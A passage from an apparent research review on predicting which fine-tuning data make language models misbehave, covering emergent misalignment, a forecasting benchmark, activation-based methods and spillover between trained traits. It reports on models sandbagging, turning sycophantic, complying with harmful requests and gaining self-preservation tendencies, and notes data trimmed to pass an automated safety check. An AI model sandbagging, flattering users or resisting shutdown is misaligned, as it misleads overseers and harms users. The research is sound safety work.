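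OpenAI's researchers had no good explanation for the cases in which the bad examples helped more. They suggest that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more salient to the model, and so help it learn good behaviour later. They also warn that they tried only one set of documents, which may have been too small. Someone who relied on the earlier study would have predicted the quiz results correctly but been wrong about the agents' behaviour.

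### Why a list of surprises is not an error rate

These cases show that researchers can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often. Experiments with unexpected results are more likely to be written up and remembered. Suppose researchers run 1,000 fine-tuning experiments and correctly foresee the results of 950. If they publish half of the 50 surprises and one in 50 of the other results, the literature will contain 25 surprises and 19 expected results. Someone who knew only the published papers would think researchers were wrong more often than right, although they were right 95% of the time. The survey on emergent misalignment has the same limitation, because the team already had a result it found surprising.

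Selection can also hide surprises, because many may go unnoticed. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley describes how much luck the discovery took. The team had trained the insecure-code model for another project, which tested whether a model could describe its own habits. OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training data, so Betley removed the most suspicious-looking examples until the rest passed. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. Betley then happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and a colleague suggested checking whether its unfavorable answer was accurate. They got the first clearly misaligned answer with a version of the "three thoughts" question. The final wording of that question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing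 wrong.

Published surprises could therefore make researchers look worse or better at forecasting than they are. Measuring their error rate requires choosing questions without regard to whether the answers are surprising, then scoring every forecast. Chen and colleagues do something like this with other models as the forecasters. The largest tests of forecasting research results cover how well methods and training runs perform, which is easier to score than misbehaviour.

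### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers. A forecaster reads descriptions of both ideas, such as two methods of bypassing a model's safety training, and predicts which will do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The test contains 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

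The researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing, with an average of about 19 papers each, to pick the better idea in each of 45 pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, all in their own area, and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Even the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, averaged only 60.0%. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same pairs the specialists judged.

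These differences are uncertain because there were only 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 (49%) and the system on 29 (64%), while someone guessing at random would usually score between 35% and 65%. The specialists' level of agreement also suggests that they had little basis for their predictions. Each agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had guessed at random.

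On the full test, which gives a clearer result, the system was right on 77% of the pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's o3 did little better. The researchers asked each model about every pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same training pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that fine-tuning helped GPT-4.1 mainly by letting it use knowledge it already had.

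Publication bias could have made this test too easy, since papers usually report that their own new method won. But the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea was better, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. It did slightly favour longer descriptions. Its accuracy was lower, at 63.6%, on 35 ideas from unpublished projects.

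Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar benefit from training. They used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. After fine-tuning, a small model with 8 billion weights picked the better idea in 77.1% of test cases, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Their main test mixes old and new results, so it tests forecasting less strictly than Wen and colleagues' test does.

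These studies weaken the case for calling a result unpredictable because it surprised researchers. If the descriptions had contained no information about the results, training could not have raised accuracy to 77%, so the specialists' poor score doesn't show that the results were unpredictable. However, the forecaster was given two methods and the benchmarks, and only had to say which method would score higher. Researchers in 2025 had not been given a question about Hitler before the survey, so to foresee that result they would have had to think of the question themselves.

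### Reading the start of a training run

Researchers also make forecasts while a model is training, when they decide whether a run is worth finishing. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on 682 real training runs. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of the code, and predicts the rest of the curve at eight points. The skill score compares the forecaster's error with the error from repeating the last observed value, so a skill of 0.66 means that the forecaster's error is typically about a third as large.

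| Type of run | Best language model | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the loss follows a smooth curve, and a program that extrapolates the curve without knowing anything about the experiment does nearly as well as the best language models. Reinforcement learning produces noisy reward curves, and most methods predict them barely better than assuming the reward will stay at its last observed value. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best forecasters of fine-tuning, did worse than that baseline on these runs, with a skill score of −0.15. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, and about a third of its lead over curve fitting came from reading the experiment's description and code.

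The public runs were harder mainly because people had recorded fewer measurements. When Zhao and colleagues removed measurements from the well-recorded curves to match and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the gap between the two groups in the error left by the best possible fit.

Failures were the hardest to foresee. The researchers mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. At 10% away, this fell to between 0.61 and 0.67, and monitors based on curve fitting did no better than chance. With false alarms limited to one in five healthy runs, only one monitor caught half of the failures, and it tracked the quantity used to label many of them as failures.

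The language models did better when told about a specific change. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the observed part of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs of models with and without the change. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the freeze would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, so this is closer to one good forecast than to 36. On pairs that differed in how the learning rate fell towards the end of training, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

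Seeing results from related runs improved the models' predictions more than having extra tools did. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while letting the models run code and search the literature made little difference in most cases. In early 2025, forecasters had no such related runs to consult if they were asked how fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code would change what it said about humanity.

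## Can misbehaviour be predicted from the training data?

By 2026, forecasters had many related training runs to consult. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on datasets from a set of 32, measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour before and after, and turned the results into AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question asks how likely a given kind of misbehaviour is to emerge from training a given model on a given dataset. The benchmark includes the many training runs in which nothing went wrong, which a list of published surprises would leave out.

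### The questions

Ten of the datasets each teach one bad habit in one field. In one, the assistant answers finance questions with exact predictions and no caveats. In another, it plays down its coding ability and gives shallow solutions, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. GPT-4o wrote these examples, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the habit but that a safety reviewer would probably not flag. Six more datasets contain correct answers to questions in subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from Dolci and UltraChat, two public collections of ordinary training data. Some of these are unaltered, and in the rest bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

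Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. In one, a financial adviser asks whether it is smart to put all of one's savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer, one of four, praises the plan. They excluded a question as ambiguous if any of three recent models picked the bad answer more than 20% of the time. Before training, the target models picked the bad answer about 3% of the time.

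A misbehaviour counts as having emerged only if it meets two conditions. First, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the model's answers to the same 200 questions before and after training, must show a rise with *p* < 0.05. With so many questions, a rise of half a percentage point can pass this test. So the average rise must also exceed

*τ* = *μ* + *Kσ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause in the same model and the same kind of misbehaviour. The researchers set *K* separately for each model, so that at most about 5% of harmless training runs would pass by accident. The rule still admits some tiny effects. In 15% of the positive cases from the other datasets, the rate rose by less than one percentage point, although leaving these cases out of the test hardly changed the best forecaster's score.

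The five stronger models in the test include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Six of the test's nine new datasets are versions of UltraChat, so the new data comes from only four sources, a narrow base for conclusions about data in general.

### How well the forecasters did

Each language model acting as a forecaster received a definition of the misbehaviour, ten sample questions, 100 training examples and a description of the target model, including its rates of misbehaviour before training. It also received a description of the two conditions in words, but not the value of *τ*, because computing *τ* takes six training runs.

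| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting itself | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model, prompted | 0.553 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Base rate for each kind of misbehaviour | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the decomposed forecaster's four signals | 0.785 |
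| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

None of the prompted frontier models ranked the cases as well as a list of how often each misbehaviour had emerged before. In balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 reached 51.0%. Too little data was probably not the problem, since forecasts from two of the models became slightly worse when Chen and colleagues showed them 200 or 350 training examples instead of 100.

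The target models were even worse at forecasting their own behaviour. But they are weaker than the frontier models and may be worse forecasters in general, so the result doesn't show that they lack special knowledge of themselves.

Seeing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset helped more, raising three frontier models' AUROC from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first such result, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for loss curves. This approach requires that someone has already trained another model on the data.

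Fine-tuning a forecaster on earlier outcomes also helped. Thinking Machines' Inkling improved from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it on its own written reasoning did not help (0.542), possibly because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to a fairly accurate forecast. Inkling usually underestimated the risk, so the training set included few cases in which misbehaviour had emerged.

The best method, which Chen and colleagues call the decomposed forecaster, is the fitted formula mentioned earlier, with a Brier score of 0.134 and a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. If it identifies harmful and harmless cases equally well, and misbehaviour emerges in 220 of 1,000 cases (about the rate in the test), it would catch about 153 of the 220 and raise about 236 false alarms. A developer could use it to decide which datasets to examine first, but would be unwise to approve or reject datasets based on its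 forecasts alone.

### Four signals and a formula

The decomposed forecaster divides the work between language models, which read the data, and a formula, which produces the probability. It uses four signals, all available before the target model's training:

- *α*, the base rate, is how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in the earlier training runs.
- *γ* measures how coherently the data push a model towards this misbehaviour.
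- *B* is the highest value of *γ* across all 16 kinds of misbehaviour.
- *b* is how often the target model already picks the bad answers.

To obtain *γ*, an agent running on GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches for hidden triggers and writes a summary of at most 200 words. The agent is not told which model or misbehaviour the question concerns. For the dataset of sycophantic business advice, the agent estimated that 98–100% of the replies simply endorsed the user's view. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the summary and some of the examples, and rates from 0 to 100 how coherent and deliberate the push towards the misbehaviour is. The average of five ratings is *γ*.

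*B* is included because of emergent misalignment, in which data that cause one kind of misbehaviour tend to cause others. A dataset's *B* correlates at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that emerge.

The method standardises each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then gives

*p* = *σ*(−1.97 + 0.96*α* + 2.40*B* − 0.50*γ* − 0.19*b*),

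where *σ*(*x*) is now the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The researchers chose the weights that gave the best log score on 2,336 earlier cases.

Suppose the office assistant's developer wants to know whether training on 1,000 customer-service conversations will make it more deceptive. If all four signals are average, the forecast is *σ*(−1.97), or 12%. If the conversations train the assistant to reassure customers regardless of the facts, *B* and *γ* might both be one standard deviation above average, which would raise the forecast to 48%. For a kind of misbehaviour whose base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast would be 71%. If *B* and *γ* are one standard deviation below average and the other signals are average, the forecast is 2%.

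*B* and *γ* are highly correlated (0.97), so the regression can offset one against the other, and the formula does just as well without *γ*. The negative weight on *γ* therefore does not mean that data aimed at a misbehaviour make it less likely.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula when it had the same four signals, but its Brier score was 0.206. Ranking cases only requires knowing that a higher base rate and a higher *B* mean more risk, while turning a rating of 70 out of 100 into a probability requires knowing how often misbehaviour emerged after similar ratings. The formula's weights reflect thousands of outcomes, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to estimate that frequency without them. Those outcomes also reflect the actual values of *τ*, and Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the difference this explains. Adjusting the language model's probabilities against past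 results would probably remove much of the error without changing its ranking.

Reading the data improves the forecasts. Without *B* and *γ*, AUROC falls from about 0.80 to 0.74. The drop is larger (0.80 to 0.70) when the kind of misbehaviour is fixed and only the model and dataset vary, which is closer to the problem a developer faces when choosing between datasets. But three of the four signals are the same for every target model and the fourth has little weight, so the formula estimates how hazardous a dataset is for models in general. Up to 40% of the variation in the earlier outcomes came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, and the formula can capture hardly any of this.

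*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes similar differences between models. Its method scores each training example by its estimated contribution to misalignment, and training on the high-scoring examples produced more misalignment. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers found no convincing explanation of what made them influential.

### Looking inside the model before training

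Several methods predict how a particular model will respond by using its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Developers have access to the activations of their own models, and anyone has access to those of open models, but an outside auditor could not apply these methods to GPT-4.1. The decomposed forecaster needs only the dataset and the target model's answers to the quiz.

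Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of training without doing any. They run the untrained model on the training examples, record the activations at the last token of each, and average them to get a vector *h* for each layer. Then they ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of *h* to its activations:

*ã* = *a* + *kh*,

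where *k* sets the strength. The share of answers that show the behaviour is the forecast.

They tested this on the kind of data that nobody can judge by reading, like the number sequences that transmitted a liking for owls. Each dataset promoted a preference for something it never mentioned. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of the preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each favourite.

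| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good, the third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth is badly wrong. Even the good forecasts may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried values of *k* from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose *k* without knowing the answer. The method also correctly predicted that the model would become less safe after training on each of four harmless or flawed datasets. But the secure-code dataset, which caused the largest drop in safety, had one of the smallest predicted drops.

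The method took about 450 seconds on one chip, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the fine-tuning itself. At these model sizes, a developer might prefer to fine-tune the model and see how it behaves. The time saved would matter more for larger models or for many candidate datasets.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that looks for one chosen trait at a time. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show its opposite. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the persona vector *v*. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model more sycophantic, which is evidence that it represents the trait. To score a training example, they compare the response in the data with the one the model would have written itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

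*d* = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response in the training data and *y*′ the model's own response. If *d* is large, the data contain more of the trait than the model already shows, so training should increase it. A sycophantic example has little effect on *d* if the model would have answered just as sycophantically.

Anthropic tested these scores on a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring examples usually showed less. This held even after another language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some high-scoring examples looked harmless. Requests for romantic role-play scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions made models more likely to make up facts.

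These tests used two small open models. They show that the scores can rank examples, but not that they can predict the probability or size of a change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which was to predict how training a model on one value would shift its adherence to others. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05.

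A vector taken from the ordinary assistant may also become less reliable after a large change in the model's character, such as the one that emergent misalignment seems to involve. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait differently depending on the persona it has adopted.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, study preference training, in which a model sees pairs of responses and learns to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. In theory, the best model after such training gives response *y* to prompt *x* with probability

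*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where *π*₀ is the model before training, *r* is the reward and *β* limits how far the model may move. Any feature more common in the chosen responses, whether or not anyone intended it, becomes part of the reward and should become more common in the model's output.

The researchers find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They group related features and compare how strongly each group activates on the chosen and the rejected responses. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolci's preference pairs, this comparison explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed across the dataset. It explained 58% when they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the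 data.

One forecast by Bhalla and colleagues was that training on Dolci would weaken a model's refusals, because in some of its pairs the chosen response complies with a dangerous request. This happened in four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. But the method requires preference pairs as well as access to the model's internals, and the 90% figure comes from prompts in Dolci itself. It shows that the method can predict what a model will learn from the data, which is easier than predicting that training on code will change what the model says about Hitler.

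Activations can also indicate which test questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the questions, recorded before fine-tuning, explained 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. The researchers had to fit this relationship to scores from models they had already fine-tuned, so the method cannot yet be used to assess a new dataset.

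### Do the forecasts help to clean the data?

If a forecast identifies a risky dataset, a developer may be able to find and remove the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues built a procedure that forecasts each kind of misbehaviour, then gives a language model the forecasts and the reasons for them and has it delete the examples that show the predicted problem. The procedure repeats until no forecast exceeds the level expected from harmless data.

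The first test was a single pass on a mixture in which half the examples were harmless, a quarter sycophantic and a quarter sandbagging. The language model caught only 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecasts and 21% with them, which still left most of them in place. Part of the difference came from the wording of the instructions, since the model caught 9% with a more neutral prompt and no forecasts.

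The procedure deleted 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the average rate of bad quiz answers after this deletion and after a random deletion of the same size.

| Target model | Nothing deleted | Forecast-guided deletion | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
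| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-guided deletion worked better than random deletion on two models and worse on the third, GPT-4.1. Random deletion should make little difference on average, yet it doubled the increase in misbehaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, so differences of this size may be due in good part to chance. The benefit of forecast-guided deletion was clearer when the researchers gave it more to remove by replacing 10% of the conversations with sycophantic ones. It then reduced the added misbehaviour by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron-3 Super.

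They then used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, to test whether this carried over from quizzes to conversation. In each audit, one model talks with the target model for up to 30 turns in a simulated setting, and a judge rates how concerning the target's behaviour was from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 audits, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82. It averaged 2.95 after training on the unfiltered conversations and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered results is too small to distinguish from zero, and in audits of 10 turns the filtered data did no better than the unfiltered.

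Methods that use activations have had some success at the same task. Kowal and colleagues mixed harmless examples with bad medical advice, insecure code and other flawed data, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the models. The unwanted traits became much weaker. Scoring with persona vectors often worked about as well as scoring with influence functions, an older technique that uses a trained model's gradients to estimate how each example affected it. Persona vectors took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. But half of each dataset was deliberately bad, so there were far more bad examples to find than in UltraChat.

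Bhalla and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unwanted feature, instead of deleting data. In most cases this made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. But of the four narrower habits they targeted, which included flattering users who proposed speculative physics, only inventing web links fell by a statistically significant amount.

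### Beyond quizzes and small datasets

All the AUROC figures for AlignmentForecastBench concern quiz answers, and the Petri result gives some reason to doubt that they carry over to conversation. A rise in bad answers also may not reflect a change in the model's propensity to misbehave. If fine-tuning only made the model worse at understanding the questions, the model would answer more randomly and choose the bad answer up to 25% of the time, compared with about 3% before. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that measurements of emergent misalignment have to separate it from this loss of capability.

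Every dataset in the benchmark has 1,000 examples, and each target model has one training recipe, chosen without regard to misbehaviour. Whether a model misbehaves can depend as much on the recipe as on the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. A forecaster would therefore need to know when training would stop, as well as what the data contained.

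The benchmark also covers only supervised fine-tuning, where a forecaster can read the responses the model will imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses during training, so a forecaster can see the tasks and the reward beforehand but not the behaviour the reward will strengthen. The target models are well behind the current frontier, and Chen and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning.

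Finally, every question names the misbehaviour to look for, which a developer facing a new kind of failure could not do. Chen and colleagues suggest using *B* to forecast whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour, but they have not yet tested this on kinds of misbehaviour that are new to the forecaster.

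## Can one predict how a trained trait spreads to other behaviour?

AlignmentForecastBench tests whether one named kind of misbehaviour can be predicted from a dataset. Developers also need to know what else will change when they train a model to have a trait they want. Suppose managers complain that the office assistant argues too much, so its developer fine-tunes it to be more cooperative. The assistant might then also become less likely to mention the duplicate invoice. That change in candour would be spillover from the training in cooperation. Hunter and colleagues measured thousands of such effects.

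### How large is the spillover?

The 24 traits in their study include cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking, sycophancy, care for animals and a tendency to claim to be sentient. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After strengthening one trait by prompting or training, the researchers gave the model at least 100 test questions on each of the 24 traits, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. They had already rewritten or dropped questions that measured several traits at once.

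The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is the score for *B* after strengthening *A*, minus the score before:

*S*(*A* → *B*) = *L*_B(after) − *L*_B(before).

To compute *L*_B, the researchers convert the judge's score *s* for each answer to *q* = (*s* + 0.5)/101 and take the log-odds, ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. They average these over the test questions and divide by the standard deviation for that trait, which puts all the traits on a common scale. The log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 5 to 10 counts about 3.5 times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. This matters for harmful traits, which usually start near zero.

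The unintended changes were typically about a quarter as large as the intended one. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
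| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The reverse effect, from *B* to *A* | 0.18 |

The best method is to run the same training on other models and assume that the target model will change in the same way. Two of the three models are closely related, which may make this method look more accurate than it is. A method that takes much less compute is to use a system prompt to tell the assistant to be cooperative before fine-tuning it. A developer can then measure how its other traits change and expect fine-tuning to have roughly similar effects.

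Claude had to forecast without seeing any results. It could read the test questions and the judge's instructions, and in most conditions the researchers also gave it a theory of how training generalises. Its forecasts had correlations of 0.21 to about 0.35, and none of the theories clearly helped more than telling it to use any method it liked.

For the forecast from human personality, Claude matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent and used correlations from the psychological literature. For example, narcissistic people tend to score low on honesty and humility, so training a model to be narcissistic should make it less honest and humble. That training hardly reduced honesty and humility (−0.08), although training for honesty and humility did reduce narcissism (−0.59). The forecasts were more accurate for traits that psychologists have studied closely. For spillover onto self-preservation,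 which has no clear human equivalent, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was slightly negative.

Such one-way effects also explain why the effect of training one trait on a second is a poor guide to the effect of training the second on the first. A developer who trains a model to be spiteful and sees which good traits weaken therefore can't assume that strengthening those traits will reduce spite. The effects in the two directions were only weakly related after fine-tuning, but they agreed much better after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56.

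### Harmless traits with harmful side effects

Some of the largest effects on harmful traits came from training that looks harmless or even desirable. The figures below are averages over the three models, and each effect was positive in all three.

| Trait strengthened | Harmful trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
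| Liking for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

In hindsight, it's easy to see why a more cooperative model might help with more harmful requests. But the same training also made models more punitive, less agreeable and less caring towards the user, and forecasts based on human psychology got the direction of each of these changes wrong. The developer of the office assistant would have been very unlikely to guess them from the word "cooperation".

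These are the most extreme of many measured effects, so they probably overstate the true effects. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. The training examples may also reflect other traits of whoever wrote them. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers written by other models, and in two of three cases its traits moved clearly towards those of the model that wrote the answers. Part of the apparent effect of cooperation could therefore come from other traits of whoever wrote the cooperative examples.

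### Drift

Some traits change in much the same way whatever a developer trains. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and estimate it for trait *B* by averaging the spillover onto *B* from all the model's other training runs:

*Ŝ*(*A* → *B*) = mean of *S*(*A*′ → *B*) over all traits *A*′ other than *A* and *B*.

This forecast hardly depends on *A*, yet its correlation with the measured spillover is 0.58, as high as the system prompt's. Much of what can be predicted about spillover therefore comes from knowing which traits change easily. A developer can use the forecast to decide what to re-test after any fine-tuning, but not to choose between training for cooperation and training for agreeableness, because it is nearly the same for both.

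When fine-tuned, Qwen3.5-9B tended to become less caring towards the user (−0.99) and more willing to claim sentience (+0.72) and to comply with harmful requests (+0.56). These changes moved it back towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the change in each trait correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one, so almost any fine-tuning may undo some of the character that post-training gave the model. Fine-tuning each model on examples meant to teach no particular trait shifted the traits in partly the same directions, but by less.

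Drift may also help explain why the forecasts from theory were weak, since correlations between human traits can't show whether a model will revert towards an earlier version of itself.

How much of the change is drift may depend on how long the training lasts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracked models as they picked up colour preferences from another model's output, much as earlier models had picked up a preference for owls. Before training, the model chose blue from a set of 30 colours with a probability of 88.5%. The first changes were broad and shared by many runs, including a fall in how often they chose blue. Differences between the runs appeared later, and they did not always match the preference being passed on. When the source model preferred one of four shades of red, the model trained on its output sometimes came to favour a neighbouring shade. A forecast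 based on drift would therefore be more accurate early in such a run than late.

### The same trait in a different subject

A developer may worry that a bad habit will spread from one kind of task to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. They did the same for sycophancy, training on legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to produce models that misbehaved rarely, often or almost always.

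The rates inside and outside the training subject followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_in).

Here *p*_in is the rate of the behaviour in the subject used for training, *p*_out is the rate in another subject, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The inverse of Φ, called the probit transform, turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. After this transform, the points for different models and settings lie close to one straight line with intercept *α* and slope *β*.

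Suppose the office assistant has learned to hide errors in sales reports, and earlier tests on similar models gave an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6 for the spread from sales reports to expense claims. If the assistant hides errors in 50% of sales reports, the forecast for expense claims is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. If it hides them in 84% of sales reports, the forecast is Φ(−0.5 + 0.6), or about 54%.

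For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results, a single line for all five models had an *R*² of at least 0.9, meaning it explained at least 90% of the variation in the data it was fitted to. For a stricter test, the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median *R*² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. *R*² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, meaning the line predicted less accurately than the left-out model's own average rate would have. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so if the forecast for expense claims is 31%, the actual rate might easily be 21% or 41%.

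When OLMo-3-7B learned to give unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A line calibrated on those four would have greatly overestimated the spread in OLMo-3-7B.

The rates also depend on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored about 547,000 of the responses using the rules from the original work on emergent misalignment, and the share counted as unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The points still lay near a straight line with a similar slope. A developer could therefore use either judge, but would have to use the same one for both calibration and the forecast.

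Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the line. A lower learning rate, for example, reduced unsafe advice on home repairs mainly because it also reduced unsafe advice on medicine. A developer could not use gentler training to teach the assistant a habit in one subject and keep it out of the others.

For unsafe advice, the slope of the line depended on which layers were trained. When the researchers trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, and when they trained only the last three it was 0.37. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects. The researchers also paired first-layer and last-layer runs that had nearly equal rates in the training subject, and the median difference outside that subject was only 2 percentage points. Where both models gave unsafe advice at least half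 the time in the training subject, the models with trained last layers gave it 28 points less often elsewhere. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made no clear difference. Models that flattered users about law flattered them about nearly everything else at the same rate.

To use the probit line, a developer still has to train the model and measure its rate in the training subject, but doesn't have to test it in every other subject. Fitting the line requires results from other models for the same pair of subjects, so there is no line for a situation that nobody has yet tested.

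### From one value to 65 others

Liu and colleagues tried to forecast spillover between values before any training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones. They trained four base models from two families on one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs or 5,000 written examples for each. The comparison covers 49 values with enough data of both kinds. They scored each model on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

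If a model's adherence to a value changes from *a* to *a*′, the effect is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) for a rise, and *G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* for a fall.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

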